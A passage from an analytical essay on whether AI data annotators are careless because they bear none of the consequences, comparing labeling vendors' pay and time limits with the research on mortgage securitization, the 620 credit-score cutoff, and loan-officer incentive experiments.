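The main objection is that checks and removal can only make annotators as careful as the developer wants them to be, and the developer may want too little care because it bears only part of the harm. If careless coding labels produce a model that writes broken programs, customers notice and switch to a competitor. But they may be happy with a chatbot that, because of careless safety labels, tells people their relatives are mentally ill.

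Suppose it costs $10 to have an expert redo a label, and each redone label prevents $40 of harm on average. For a coding label, the developer would have borne $30 of that harm, so it pays for the check. For a safety label, the developer would have borne only $4 and users and third parties would have borne the other $36, so the check isn't worth $10 to the developer even though it is well worth that to society.

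A developer that cared only about sales would also look harder for overly strict safety labels than for overly lenient ones, because paying customers complain when a model refuses reasonable requests.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether developers check safety labels less. The obvious test would be to compare how often a developer redoes each kind of label, but job advertisements don't give those figures. One advertisement does offer slight evidence against the objection. The role in Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager, Knowledge* covers data for both safety evaluations and the model's capabilities, so Anthropic doesn't seem to treat safety data as a low priority. But this evidence is weak, because one manager can easily check two kinds of labels unequally. The objection remains a plausible but unproven prediction about how incentives affect developers.

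Defenders of checking can reply that the developer's share of the harm is bigger than it looks. A scandal over dangerous advice can drive away customers who never received any. Victims can sue over what the chatbot told them without finding the label responsible, so the attribution problem protects annotators much more than the developer. Regulators can also demand better checks before anyone gets hurt, or fine a developer when each victim has lost too little to sue.

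In the example, these pressures only have to raise the developer's share of the harm from $4 to a little over $10 for it to start redoing safety labels. That seems achievable when the harm is dramatic and easy to trace to a chatbot. It's much less likely when the harm is spread thinly or the victim never discovers it. A father whose child now wrongly believes he is bipolar may not know that a chatbot was involved, so he won't complain, sue or call a regulator.

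The reply is also a partial concession, because it depends on courts, regulators and public anger to shift losses from the public to the developer, even though annotators still bear none of those losses.

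## The case that bad labels come from the task and the working conditions

The moral hazard argument and the case for checking both assume that a careful annotator produces a good label, and they disagree only about how to make annotators careful. People who hold the third view doubt that assumption. They think an annotator can want to get the ibuprofen question right and still fail because the vendor gave her two minutes for it or because she misunderstands what the model can do. They also argue that careful people disagree on many other questions. If this view is right, making annotators bear the consequences of bad labels would at best improve them indirectly.

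### Time, pay and training

A worker at the vendor Telus described checking whether YouTube videos broke the rules. A video could be three hours long, but the vendor allowed five minutes to check it and paid for only those five minutes even if the worker took ten.

This account comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy group TechEquity. Between April and July of that year they surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 of them for about an hour each. The respondents worked for 28 vendors, in jobs such as grading chatbot answers, rating search results and moderating content.

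Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour, for a median of 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents got paid for waiting. Someone with the median wage and median paid hours who also waited eight hours unpaid would have made less than $12 an hour. Of the 69% who had to meet a target time for each task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately. Only 14% found the standards for staying in good standing completely clear, and 36% called their training ineffective.

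According to the summary, 87% regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for, but that figure includes everyone except the 13% who answered "never". A smaller but still large share, 46%, said it happened several times a week or more.

Some annotators also judged work outside their field. A business expert at Outlier had an answer marked down by a reviewer with no business expertise, and managers told workers in that position to raise their average by finishing more tasks instead of appealing. Google used to encourage its raters to skip answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. A generalist who does that with the ibuprofen question will grade the tone and the tidy paragraphs, and will therefore prefer Answer A.

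None of this fits the standard moral hazard story very well, because that story assumes the buyer wants more care than it gets and can't see what is missing. Anyone who allows five minutes for a three-hour video knows that nobody will watch it all. These workers also faced penalties, many of which punished slowness. Nearly a third said a vendor had suspended them at some point, usually without pay, and workers at Outlier could lose all their pay for a task if the timer ran out.

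A union's survey of its own constituency is better evidence of annotators' working conditions than of how those conditions affect label quality. TechEquity and AWU-CWA told respondents in the introduction to their questionnaire, *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, that the results would support organizations "working to build worker power". The union tested the questionnaire on its members, then distributed it through social media and worker networks. People with grievances had more reason to fill it in, so the percentages may well be too high for American annotators as a whole. But workers know whether they were paid for a task that expired. The survey is weakest on the link between conditions and quality, because nobody checked the respondents' labels. One fact checker guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of the bad work, and annotators would naturally rather blame the instructions than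 their own carelessness.

Other researchers have found similar conditions elsewhere. For AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, two reporters interviewed more than 50 contractors for Outlier and its competitors. Workers on different continents confirmed that an unfinished task could pay nothing. According to Outsource Accelerator, Fairwork, a research project that rates online employers, surveyed 752 workers in 94 countries and found that unpaid tasks took up 26.8% of their time. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed only 30 annotators, all Latin American, and found that half got paid only sometimes or infrequently.

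Advertised pay looks better in late 2026. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* gives a median of $50 an hour across 49 platforms, but advertised rates don't account for unpaid hours.

Suppose the vendor fined the Telus worker $5 for every bad video they missed. If the task closed after five minutes, the worker could only choose the five minutes most likely to contain something bad, and the fine would amount to a pay cut. If the worker could keep watching after the paid time ended, a large enough fine might improve the label, but only through unpaid work. The vendor could get the same result by paying for the extra time.

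A penalty for bad labels is more useful when annotators can decline tasks. Someone who knows nothing about blood-pressure drugs would then skip a comparison of answers about them instead of guessing. When the standards are unclear, a penalty mostly gives annotators another reason to work out what the reviewer wants.

Better support can raise annotators' accuracy without penalizing them for mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relabeled a set of verified comparisons in several ways. People without AI tools for fact-checking or background knowledge matched the verified labels 81% of the time on one group of tasks and 76% on another. A process that combined human guidance, a language model and similar examples retrieved for reference matched them 93% and 84% of the time. The same project produced the verified labels, which may have favored its own method, but the gap is large.

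### Careful people who disagree

Even with plenty of time and good pay, annotators would often choose different answers. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined two sets of preference labels in which several annotators had judged each pair of answers. The annotators disagreed about which was better on 39% of the pairs in one set and 24% in the other, even after the researchers excluded pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was only 0.27 and 0.39 respectively.

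One of the disputed pairs consisted of two answers to a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer was 356 words long and the other was 53. People can disagree about which length they prefer without either side making an error.

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs and looked for the causes of each disagreement, allowing for more than one. Length played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in one set and 44% in the other. In about a fifth, the user's request could reasonably mean two different things. They concluded that most disagreements came from individual taste rather than annotators' errors.

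I'd put it less strongly than they do.

 

That conclusion goes further than the evidence supports, because nearly every pair of answers differs in length, including the pairs on which an annotator guessed. Agreement rates can't settle the question either. In the ibuprofen example, annotators chose B 82% of the time because they guessed on a fifth of the comparisons, and any two of them would agree about 70% of the time (0.82² + 0.18²). Careful annotators would produce the same figures if 18% of them honestly preferred A. *TaP* (2025) reports agreement of nearly 80% on 300 comparisons, but readers can't tell from that figure how much of the disagreement came from carelessness.

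Annotators agree more when the question is narrower. For *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators judged whether a response broke one specific written rule. They agreed on 88.9% of 90 responses, with a kappa of 0.76. This suggests that much of the disagreement over preferences comes from how open-ended the question is, although a narrow question also takes less effort to answer carefully.

Unanimity is much rarer than agreement between two people. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on about 25% of the turns. Unanimity would be about that rare even if each person independently gave the usual answer 76% of the time.

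Careful people also disagree about harm. In the DICES dataset, 123 annotators judged the safety of the same 350 conversations. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained simple models to predict each annotator's labels and compared the patterns with those of safety experts. Some annotators had marked conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, though the task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Those labels are errors, and better training would prevent many of them. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, which the rules didn't clearly cover. Judgments also differed between groups. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, college-educated annotators as a group labeled it unsafe, while those with a high school education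 or less labeled it safe. Clearer rules could make everyone's labels match in such a case, but somebody would have to decide whose view the rules should follow.

Oesterling and colleagues also had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons. Any two of them gave conflicting labels on 10% to 20% of the answers. A language model has no reason to skim to finish early, so moral hazard can't explain those conflicts. Hiring experts wouldn't end the disagreement. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats disagreement among experts as something to study in its own right, "not just a data-cleaning issue."

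Penalizing annotators for disagreement can hide real differences in preference. Suppose 70% of careful annotators prefer the short necklace answer, and the vendor docks the pay of anyone who disagrees with the majority. An annotator who prefers the long answer then has a reason to mark the short one. If most of the minority does the same, the recorded share might rise from 70% to 95%, and the gap between the reward model's scores for the two answers would grow from about 0.8 to 2.9. Agreement between any two annotators would rise from 58% to about 90%, so the developer might think the penalty had improved the work, even though it had removed the information that almost a third of annotators preferred the long answer.

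A share in the model's success would instead reward an annotator for choosing the answer that most users want. But she would still be guessing at other people's preferences when the developer had asked for hers. With safety labels, the minority may also be the people who noticed the harm. Oesterling and colleagues found that most demographic groups objected to some conversations that the overall majority had labeled safe.

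### Mistaken beliefs about the model

An annotator can be careful and honest but wrong about what the model can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a self-driving car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one well away from it. The cliff road is better for a car that never slips, but if the car sometimes slips, an annotator who prefers that road is training it to risk driving off the edge.

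In their model, the probability that an annotator prefers route 1 to route 2 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−α(A(1) − A(2)))

Here A measures how good the moves along a route are if the car drives as well as the annotator believes it can, and α measures how consistently she follows that judgment. Two equally careful annotators can therefore choose differently if they believe different things about the car.

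Dandekar and colleagues first simulated the problem on a grid with a goal and two cliffs, using artificial labels and an agent that sometimes moved at random. When the agent moved at random half the time, labels based on perfect control led to an average score of −8.45, compared with −7.36 for labels based on the true error rate. Labels based on the true rate gave the best result at three of the four error rates they tried, but at 10%, labels based on perfect control did better.

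They then ran an experiment with people recruited online. Some watched a video of a car driving well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched no video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. Each pair showed a faster drive and a more cautious one, both legal. People who had seen the crashes favored the cautious clips more than people who had seen the good driving (p = 0.015, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference).

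The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the people who had watched no video. The researchers collected data from 259 people but analyzed only 138, mostly because of attention checks, and used only answers that participants were extremely confident about. Still, a short video changed participants' labels even though no group had more of a stake in the car than another.

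The same problem plausibly arises with chatbots. Suppose one answer gives an exact drug dose and another tells the user to ask a pharmacist. An annotator looks up the dose, finds that it's correct and prefers the first answer. Her choice is sound if the model reliably gives correct doses, but if this one was a lucky guess, she has rewarded the model for guessing.

A penalty can't correct a mistaken belief if the annotator doesn't know it is mistaken. Some economists similarly blame mortgage losses on mistaken beliefs about house prices, not on bad incentives. A large stake might motivate the annotator to find out more, but she often can't. AlgorithmWatch found that Outlier gives clients and projects code names, such as Jellyfish Rubrics, and one worker said Outlier strictly forbids discussing who the client might be. The developer is in a much better position to find mistakes, because it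 can measure how often its model gets doses wrong and tell the annotators. Dandekar and colleagues recommend that developers do this and also show annotators how the latest version of the model behaves as training continues.

### Buying on price

Defenders of the moral hazard argument have a good reply, which is that competition pushes vendors to offer bad working conditions when developers can't judge label quality. Suppose one vendor gives its annotators four minutes for each comparison and charges $1.50, while another gives them two minutes and charges 80 cents. A developer that can't tell whose labels are better will choose the cheaper vendor, and the other will have to cut its times or lose the business. In that case, the short time limit isn't a rival explanation for bad labels.

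Some features of the market fit this reply. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counted at least 30 data-work companies that supply Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. A single customer can account for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue. In 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, a year after American workers on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google told the Guardian that it wanted to improve efficiency and would move the work to new suppliers. The timing is consistent with Google seeking a lower price, but doesn't prove it.

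One worker whom AWU-CWA and TechEquity interviewed said the man in charge of rating projects for Google had told team members to get their times down or lose their jobs, "because we don't have this project yet."

But many developers don't simply take the lowest bid. AITraining.jobs found that, for the same kind of work, the best-paying platform typically advertises more than four times the rate of the worst-paying one, which it could hardly afford to do if developers simply chose the lowest bid. And a developer that buys cheap labels may know their quality and consider it good enough.

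Where bad labels do come from the task and the working conditions, it matters a great deal who bears the losses. Fining an annotator for errors caused by a short time limit doesn't remove the cause, because she can't change the limit, and it makes her conditions harder to bear. The vendor can lengthen the limit, improve the training and rewrite the instructions, and it might do so if it bore the losses. That wouldn't do much to correct mistaken beliefs unless the developer also shared what it knew about the model, and people would still disagree about the necklace.

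## Whether securitization made mortgage lenders screen less

Economists have tested the moral hazard argument much more thoroughly on mortgages than on labels, because every loan leaves a record of whether the borrower repaid. The argument predicts that lenders check borrowers less carefully when they expect to sell the loans. Comparing sold loans with kept ones isn't enough to test this prediction, because lenders and investors both choose which loans are sold. If the sold loans did worse, the lenders may have screened carelessly, or they may have screened everyone carefully and sold the bad loans.

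### Borrowers at 619 and 621

In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) tried to get around this problem by comparing borrowers just above and just below a credit score cutoff. The American FICO score sums up a person's credit history in one number, and a higher number means a safer borrower. In the mid-1990s, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac warned lenders about borrowers who scored below 620. Keys and colleagues argued that the private investors who later bought most of the riskier mortgages adopted the same cutoff, which made a loan at 621 easier to sell than a loan at 619. The two borrowers are otherwise almost identical, so if the loans at 621 default more often, a likely reason is that the lender expected to sell them and didn't bother to gather soft information.

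The data covered more than a million home-purchase loans from 2001 to 2006. All were subprime, meaning roughly that they went to riskier borrowers without a government guarantee, and lenders had sold all of them to investors. Keys and colleagues concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which borrowers gave no proof of income. They fitted a smooth curve to the results on each side of the cutoff:

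Y = α + βT + θf(s) + δT·f(s) + ε

Here s is the number of points above or below 620, and Y is either the number of loans at that score or the share that defaulted. T is 1 at 620 or above and 0 below it, ε is noise, and f is a flexible curve that equals zero at the cutoff. β is therefore the size of the jump between the two curves at 620.

Keys and colleagues found about twice as many low-documentation loans just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Interest rates and down payments hardly differed between the two groups. Yet the borrowers just above 620, despite their slightly better scores, had a 10% to 25% higher default rate within two years. The average default rate was about 5%, so the gap was between half a percentage point and one point.

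Lenders might still have kept their better loans from above 620 and sold the rest. To check, Keys and colleagues looked separately at independent lenders, which had no deposits to fund loans and so had little choice but to sell them all. Among these lenders' borrowers, those just below 620 were still about 15% less likely to default after a year than those just above it.

Fully documented loans had their own cutoff, at 600. Again there were about twice as many loans above it as below, but this time the default rates didn't differ significantly. We would expect this under the moral hazard argument, because a lender who already has proof of income and savings has less soft information left to gather.

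The paper persuaded many people. The belief that selling loans had made lenders careless also influenced Congress, which in 2010 required the industry to keep a small share of the risk on the mortgages it securitized.

### Whose rule was it?

Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, object that lenders themselves used the 620 cutoff to decide how carefully to screen. In a longer working paper, they trace the cutoff to a 1995 letter in which Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of borrowers above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a "particularly detailed review" below 620. Fannie Mae issued similar guidance. Neither company refused to buy loans below 620, but both could sue or drop a lender that ignored the instructions. They also built the cutoffs into the software that most lenders used to assess applications. An applicant at 619 was therefore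 more likely than one at 620 to have a person review the file and perhaps ask for an interview. Lenders used the same software for loans they meant to keep.

A lender that keeps every loan can still have a good reason for such a cutoff. In Bubb and Kaufman's model, a share x of borrowers with a given score will repay. Investigating an applicant costs c for each dollar lent and exposes a future defaulter with probability q. If defaulters repay nothing, investigating is worthwhile when

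(1 − x)q > c, or x < 1 − c/q

Suppose c is 1 cent and q is 20%. The lender then investigates only applicants whose chance of repaying is below 95%. Just above that cutoff, it investigates nobody, and 5% of borrowers default. Just below it, the lender screens out a fifth of the future defaulters, so only about 4% of borrowers default. The default rate is about a quarter higher just above the cutoff, even though this lender sells none of its loans.

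To tell the two explanations apart, one needs to know whether a loan's chance of being sold also jumps at 620. Keys and colleagues' main dataset couldn't answer that, because it contained only sold loans. It showed that the number of sold loans jumped, but that number depends on two things:

P(an applicant gets a loan that the lender sells) = P(the applicant gets a loan) × P(the lender sells it, once made)

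Suppose 1,000 people apply at each credit score. At 619 the lender approves 300 and sells 270 of the loans, and at 621 it approves 600 and sells 540. It sells twice as many loans at 621, but it keeps 10% of its loans at both scores, so it has the same amount at stake in each decision.

Bubb and Kaufman's dataset included loans that lenders had kept. In the table below, conforming loans were small enough for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy, and jumbo loans were too large. Low- and full-documentation loans can be either. Lenders sell almost all the government-insured loans in the last row. The jumps are in percentage points.

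| Loans | Default rate just below 620 | Jump in defaults at 620 | Share sold just below 620 | Jump in share sold at 620 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conforming, 2003–2007 | 23.2% | +3.3 | 93.5% | −0.6 |
| Jumbo, 2003–2007 | 31.2% | +3.4 | 80.7% | +2.0 |
| Low-documentation, 2003–2007 | 22.4% | +7.9 | 91.7% | −0.9 |
| Full-documentation, 2003–2007 | 25.2% | +0.9 | 93.4% | −0.4 |
| Government-insured, 2008–2009 | 13.4% | +0.9 | 99.9% | +0.1 |

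Defaults rose at a credit score of 620 in every group of loans, but only jumbo loans became noticeably easier to sell there. The private investors who were supposed to have caused the cutoff had also almost stopped buying mortgages by 2008, yet the jump in the number of loans at 620 was largest in 2009 and 2010.

Bubb and Kaufman then applied the original method to loans that lenders had kept. The number of these loans also jumped at 620, and their default rate rose by 6.5 percentage points. By the original paper's reasoning, this would be evidence that keeping loans makes lenders careless.

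### Separate markets and two state laws

Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, replied with data that also covered loans banks had kept. They argued that loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac belonged to a different market from loans bound for private investors, and that researchers should analyze the two separately. W. Scott Frame (2017), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, summarizes their results in a survey of this literature, *Agency Conflicts in Residential Mortgage Securitization*. Among low-documentation loans bound for private investors, those with credit scores above 620 were more likely to sell, sold at a different speed, and defaulted more than those below 620. Keys and colleagues found no such differences for fully documented loans or for loans bound for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac.

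Nobody can be sure which market a loan was headed for when the lender made it. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) found in *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* that 18% of conforming loans had belonged to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac at one time and to private investors at another. They also objected to singling out low-documentation loans. Asking for proof of income is part of screening, the behavior under study, and lenders asked for it less often above a credit score of 620. Selecting the loans for which they didn't ask can therefore bias the result.

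The sizes of the effects are also hard to believe. In one lender's data, an earlier version of the reply found that the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 points at a credit score of 620, from a base of over 90%, while defaults rose by 10 points, from a base of about 12%. The extra sales alone seem unlikely to have nearly doubled the default rate, even though a lender that keeps fewer than 10 loans in 100 cuts its exposure by more than a sixth if it keeps 1.7 fewer.

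Keys and colleagues also argued that a lender is less exposed if it can sell a loan sooner. They first reported that low-documentation loans with credit scores above 620 sold 1.9 months sooner than those below, then corrected this to 1.1 months. Bubb and Kaufman got 0.61 months when they tried to reproduce it. Few loans default in so short a time. Jumbo loans just above the cutoff sold about three weeks sooner than those just below it. Under 1% of the jumbo loans near the cutoff defaulted in those extra weeks, compared with more than 31% that defaulted eventually.

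The other main dispute was about laws against predatory lending that Georgia and New Jersey introduced in the early 2000s. The laws let borrowers hold investors liable for a lender's abuses, and credit-rating agencies became reluctant to rate pools that contained such loans. Keys and colleagues treated this as a natural experiment, reasoning that if lenders had chosen the 620 cutoff for their own reasons, making loans harder to sell shouldn't have affected it. But the jump in the number of sold loans at 620 shrank by about 95% while the laws were in force and came back after both states weakened them.

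Bubb and Kaufman raised three objections. First, defaults in these two states didn't jump at 620 before the laws, and while the laws were in force, borrowers above the line defaulted less than those below it. If moral hazard were the cause, borrowers above the line would have defaulted more before the laws, and the gap would have disappeared under them. Second, the laws restricted risky lending directly. Georgia, for example, prohibited some expensive loans unless the lender reasonably believed the borrower could pay. Third, the share of loans sold rose slightly compared with neighboring states, by 0.3 points in one state and 0.5 in the other, rather than falling. This third objection is weaker because the figures cover all mortgages, so a fall in the small subprime part of the market might not show in the average. The first is more damaging, since the original result doesn't appear in the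 two states that were supposed to confirm it.

Bubb and Kaufman seem to me to have won the argument about the cutoff.

Lenders had their own reasons to screen more carefully below 620, so the jump in defaults there can't show how selling loans affected their screening. But this doesn't prove that selling loans was harmless, and Bubb and Kaufman call that question open in their working paper. Frame concludes that securitization probably didn't cause any loosening of screening "beyond that implied by the existence of low documentation mortgages." That exception is big, because lending without proof of income is itself a way of not screening, and lenders might have done much less of it if they had been required to keep the loans.

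### Evidence away from the cutoff

Purnanandam (2011), in *Originate-to-distribute Model and the Subprime Mortgage Crisis*, compared banks instead of credit scores and found that banks that had made many loans for sale before the crisis had made unusually bad ones. Differences in borrowers' observable quality, the location of the homes and the banks' cost of capital didn't explain this. Frame points out, however, that the data lacked credit scores, the size of the loan relative to the home's value, and the type of mortgage. Banks that sold many loans may therefore have made visibly risky ones, with investors' full knowledge.

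Testing the moral hazard argument requires evidence about things the lender could see and the investor couldn't. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, looked for it in securitized subprime loans from 1997 to 2006. They argue that as securitization grew, lenders had more reason to favor applicants who looked good on the characteristics reported to investors, even if they looked bad on characteristics that weren't reported.

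Suppose two applicants both score 680, but one works for a firm that is about to close. A lender that keeps its loans finds this out and rejects that applicant, while one that sells its loans accepts both. When lenders switch to selling their loans, a score of 680 goes with more defaults than before, and a statistical model fitted to the older loans will predict too few. Rajan and colleagues found that a model fitted to loans from a period of low securitization did predict too few defaults later, especially among borrowers for whom soft information, such as job security, mattered most. Falling house prices could cause the same error in any such model, but they don't so easily explain why the errors were concentrated among those borrowers.

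Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil (2014), in *Securitization and Loan Performance*, used everything one large bank recorded on 721,767 loans between 2004 and early 2008. The bank sold 89% of them. Loans that it could expect to sell easily went bad more often, but this finding relies on the same credit-score cutoffs and has the same weakness. More surprisingly, the loans the bank kept did worse than the loans it sold. Investors bought loans some time after the bank had made them, so they could avoid borrowers who had already missed payments, or places where house prices had begun to fall. Frame notes that the difference disappears when loans that defaulted very early are left out. A bank that was careless because it expected to sell its loans could therefore end up holding the worst of them.

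*Liar's Loan?*, a separate paper by Jiang, Nelson and Vytlacil on the same kind of data, compared loans that came through brokers with loans the bank made directly. The brokers' loans were worse, but recorded characteristics of the loan and the borrower accounted for over three-quarters of the difference, so the bank could see most of what was wrong with them and lent anyway. With low-documentation loans, the difference came from things the records didn't show, and borrowers who lied about their income may account for about half of it.

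Some lenders could have guessed which borrowers were lying. Frame describes a study of New Century, a subprime lender that later failed, whose records showed whether a borrower was self-employed. People on a salary can easily document their income, unlike many self-employed people. New Century knew which low-documentation loans had gone to salaried borrowers, which its investors didn't know, and those loans did especially badly.

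Default rates measure screening only indirectly, since a carefully screened borrower can still lose a job and default. Choi and Kim (2020), in *Does Securitization Weaken Screening Incentives?*, measured how long lenders took to process each application. At the end of 2007, private investors largely stopped buying mortgages. Jumbo loans became hard to sell, while Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept buying conforming ones. Lenders then began spending significantly more time on jumbo applications than on conforming ones. The difference grew most at banks with less capital, banks that had relied more on selling loans, and larger banks.

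This is probably the best evidence that lenders take more care when they expect to keep a loan. It comes closer than a default rate to measuring screening effort, and it doesn't use the 620 cutoff. Other explanations are possible, though. Large loans may have started to look riskier as the crisis spread, and a bank short of money can also take longer to process an application while it decides whether it can afford to lend.

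### What the insiders believed

American house prices peaked in July 2006 and fell by more than 27% over the next five and a half years. A borrower who can't keep up the payments can usually sell the house and repay the loan, unless the house is worth less than the debt. Falling prices therefore led to defaults on many loans that would have been safe in 2004. A lender that expects prices to keep rising also has little reason to screen borrowers, even if it keeps every loan, because it expects to get its money back by selling the house.

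Some economists think beliefs about house prices mattered more than incentives. Christopher Foote, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen argued in 2012 that people made reasonable decisions based on beliefs that turned out to be much too optimistic. They said the facts of the crisis contradict the popular story that financial insiders deceived borrowers and investors. Frame cites earlier work by Gerardi, Willen and others on analysts at large investment banks. The analysts understood that a fall in prices would cause many subprime defaults, but they considered a large, widespread fall very unlikely.

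In 2014, Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong tested insiders' beliefs by studying the personal home purchases and sales of mid-level managers who worked in securitization between 2004 and 2006. If these managers had known that a crash was coming, they could have sold their houses or put off buying. On average they did neither, and some groups bought more aggressively.

This is good evidence against the idea that insiders sold loans they expected to fail. It is weaker evidence against moral hazard, because someone can believe that house prices will rise and still not call an applicant's employer. The managers in the study also didn't decide whether to make that call.

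Beliefs and prices explain the size of the losses better than moral hazard does. In Keys and colleagues' data, 7.8% of low-documentation loans made in 2005 were in default after roughly a year, compared with 15.5% of those made in 2006. Lenders had been selling more than 92% of loans in this part of the market since 2004, so their stake can't have changed enough to double the default rate. Moral hazard better explains why some loans did worse than others that looked the same to investors.

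### From loans to labels

The evidence for moral hazard in lending is strongest where soft information matters most, and labels are mostly soft information. A preference label on the ibuprofen question is like a low-documentation loan, while a coding task with automatic tests is closer to a fully documented one. If the comparison holds, separating annotators from the consequences should lower the quality of medical advice and safety labels more than that of code labels.

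Rajan and colleagues' finding suggests that measures of feedback quality could also become less reliable over time. A vendor that knows the developer checks agreement rates and time per task has a reason to improve those figures, whether or not the judgments get better. A developer that still relies on what a 90% agreement rate implied early on could then overestimate quality, much as the default models underestimated defaults.

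As large buyers of loans, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac got lenders across the industry to screen borrowers with credit scores below 620 more carefully, through written instructions, software and the threat of ending the relationship. This supports the view that developers can get careful work without making anyone share their losses. Frame also reports a study he co-wrote on subprime securities, which found that the pools of loans the two companies bought did better than other pools in the same deals, although they had looked equally risky beforehand. The difference was concentrated in low-documentation loans and among issuers that depended heavily on the two companies' business. A developer that provides a large share of a vendor's revenue may have similar influence.

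But Frame describes another study in which a shared interest seemed to help. Losses were lower when the lender was affiliated with the company that packaged or serviced the loans, but only in the half of the deals with the largest share of low-documentation loans. Such an affiliation is more like a developer owning its annotation vendor than giving each annotator a share in the model.

The comparison between mortgage lenders and annotators is weakest on outcomes. Keys and colleagues could see which of more than a million loans had defaulted, and economists still disagree about what caused a gap of about one percentage point in default rates. Labels have no comparable outcome to observe, so carelessness among annotators is even harder to prove.

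Lenders also used to bear the risk of their loans, so it makes sense to ask whether they became less careful when they could sell them. Annotators have never borne the losses from a bad model, so there is no earlier period to compare with. A developer's own employees don't provide a clean comparison either, since they also earn almost nothing for one more careful label. Researchers can test whether giving a stake to people who had none makes them judge more carefully, as some have done by changing how loan officers are paid.

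## Whether people judge more carefully when they share in the result

### Loan officers on three kinds of pay

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, had loan officers from several Indian banks judge old applications for small-business loans of about $3,000 to $10,000. The lender that supplied the files already knew which borrowers had fallen behind, so the researchers could pay an officer for good judgment the same day instead of waiting months to see who defaulted. They analyzed 14,369 decisions by 206 officers, who typically had about ten years' experience.

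In each session, an officer judged six files without knowing the mix: four good loans, one that had gone bad, and one the lender had turned down, which also counted as bad. The researchers assigned the pay scheme at random. The amounts below are in rupees. A typical officer normally earned about 125 rupees ($2.50) an hour.

| Pay scheme | Approves a good loan | Approves a bad loan | Declines a loan |
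|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20 | 0 | 10 |
| High-stakes | 50 | −100 | 0 |
| Volume | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Under baseline pay, an officer who approved every loan would earn 80 rupees a session, and one who judged every loan correctly would earn 100. Under high-stakes pay, approving every loan would earn nothing and judging every loan correctly would earn 200, so the gain from good judgment rose from 20 rupees to 200. Under volume pay, an officer who declined the two bad loans would earn 40 rupees less than one who approved everything.

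The software recorded how many sections of each file the officer opened, such as the balance sheet or the report of a visit to the business, as a measure of care. In some sessions, officers paid 3 rupees for each section they opened beyond the two most basic ones, out of an allowance they could otherwise keep.

High-stakes pay made loan officers more careful. Compared with the baseline, they opened about 0.4 more sections per file when reading was free (the average was about 5) and 0.8 to 1.2 more when they had to pay to read (the average was about 4). They were also 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had gone bad, though they approved almost as many loans overall. The lender would have made $149 to $176 more on each loan they approved. Volume pay raised the approval rate by about 8 percentage points, from 71%, and cut profit per loan by up to 5% of the median loan.

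This is the best experimental evidence that a stake makes people judge more carefully, and it comes from professionals doing something very close to their normal job. But a large increase in the stake led to only a fairly small increase in reading. Officers also got only 64% of their decisions right across the experiment, while approving every file would have been right 67% of the time. That comparison is a little unfair to the officers, because a bad loan costs a lender more than a good one earns. Still, much of what determined whether a borrower repaid evidently wasn't in the file or wasn't visible to the officers who read it.

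Money doesn't explain most of the care the officers took, either. Under baseline pay, buying every section of all six files cost 108 rupees and could add at most 20 to an officer's bonus, so an officer who cared only about money would have bought next to nothing. Yet when officers had to pay, they opened about four sections per file, only two of which were free. Under volume pay, which rewarded them for approving everything, they still declined about a fifth of the applications. Cole and colleagues suspect that reputation and career prospects motivated them. Officers close to retirement opened fewer sections than young ones, and officers from private banks, where promotion probably depends more on merit, opened more than those from public banks.

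An officer at the 75th percentile of effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while moving from baseline to high-stakes pay raised effort by only 23%. A bank that wanted careful screening might therefore gain more from choosing its officers well than from changing how it paid them. Defenders of selective hiring make roughly the same argument about annotators.

### Late pay, possible losses and generous ratings

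A stake in a model would usually pay out months after the labeling, so it matters whether people respond to delayed pay. Cole and colleagues tested this by paying some bonuses 90 days after the session. Officers on high-stakes pay bought about 1.2 more sections per file than officers on the baseline when the money came immediately, but about 0.5 fewer than the baseline when it came 90 days later.

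The delay also reduced the harm from volume pay. Officers who had to wait for their volume bonuses still approved a lot of loans, but the loans were more profitable. Both results make sense if officers care less about money they won't see for three months. An annotator who isn't sure her project will exist next week has even more reason to discount a distant bonus.

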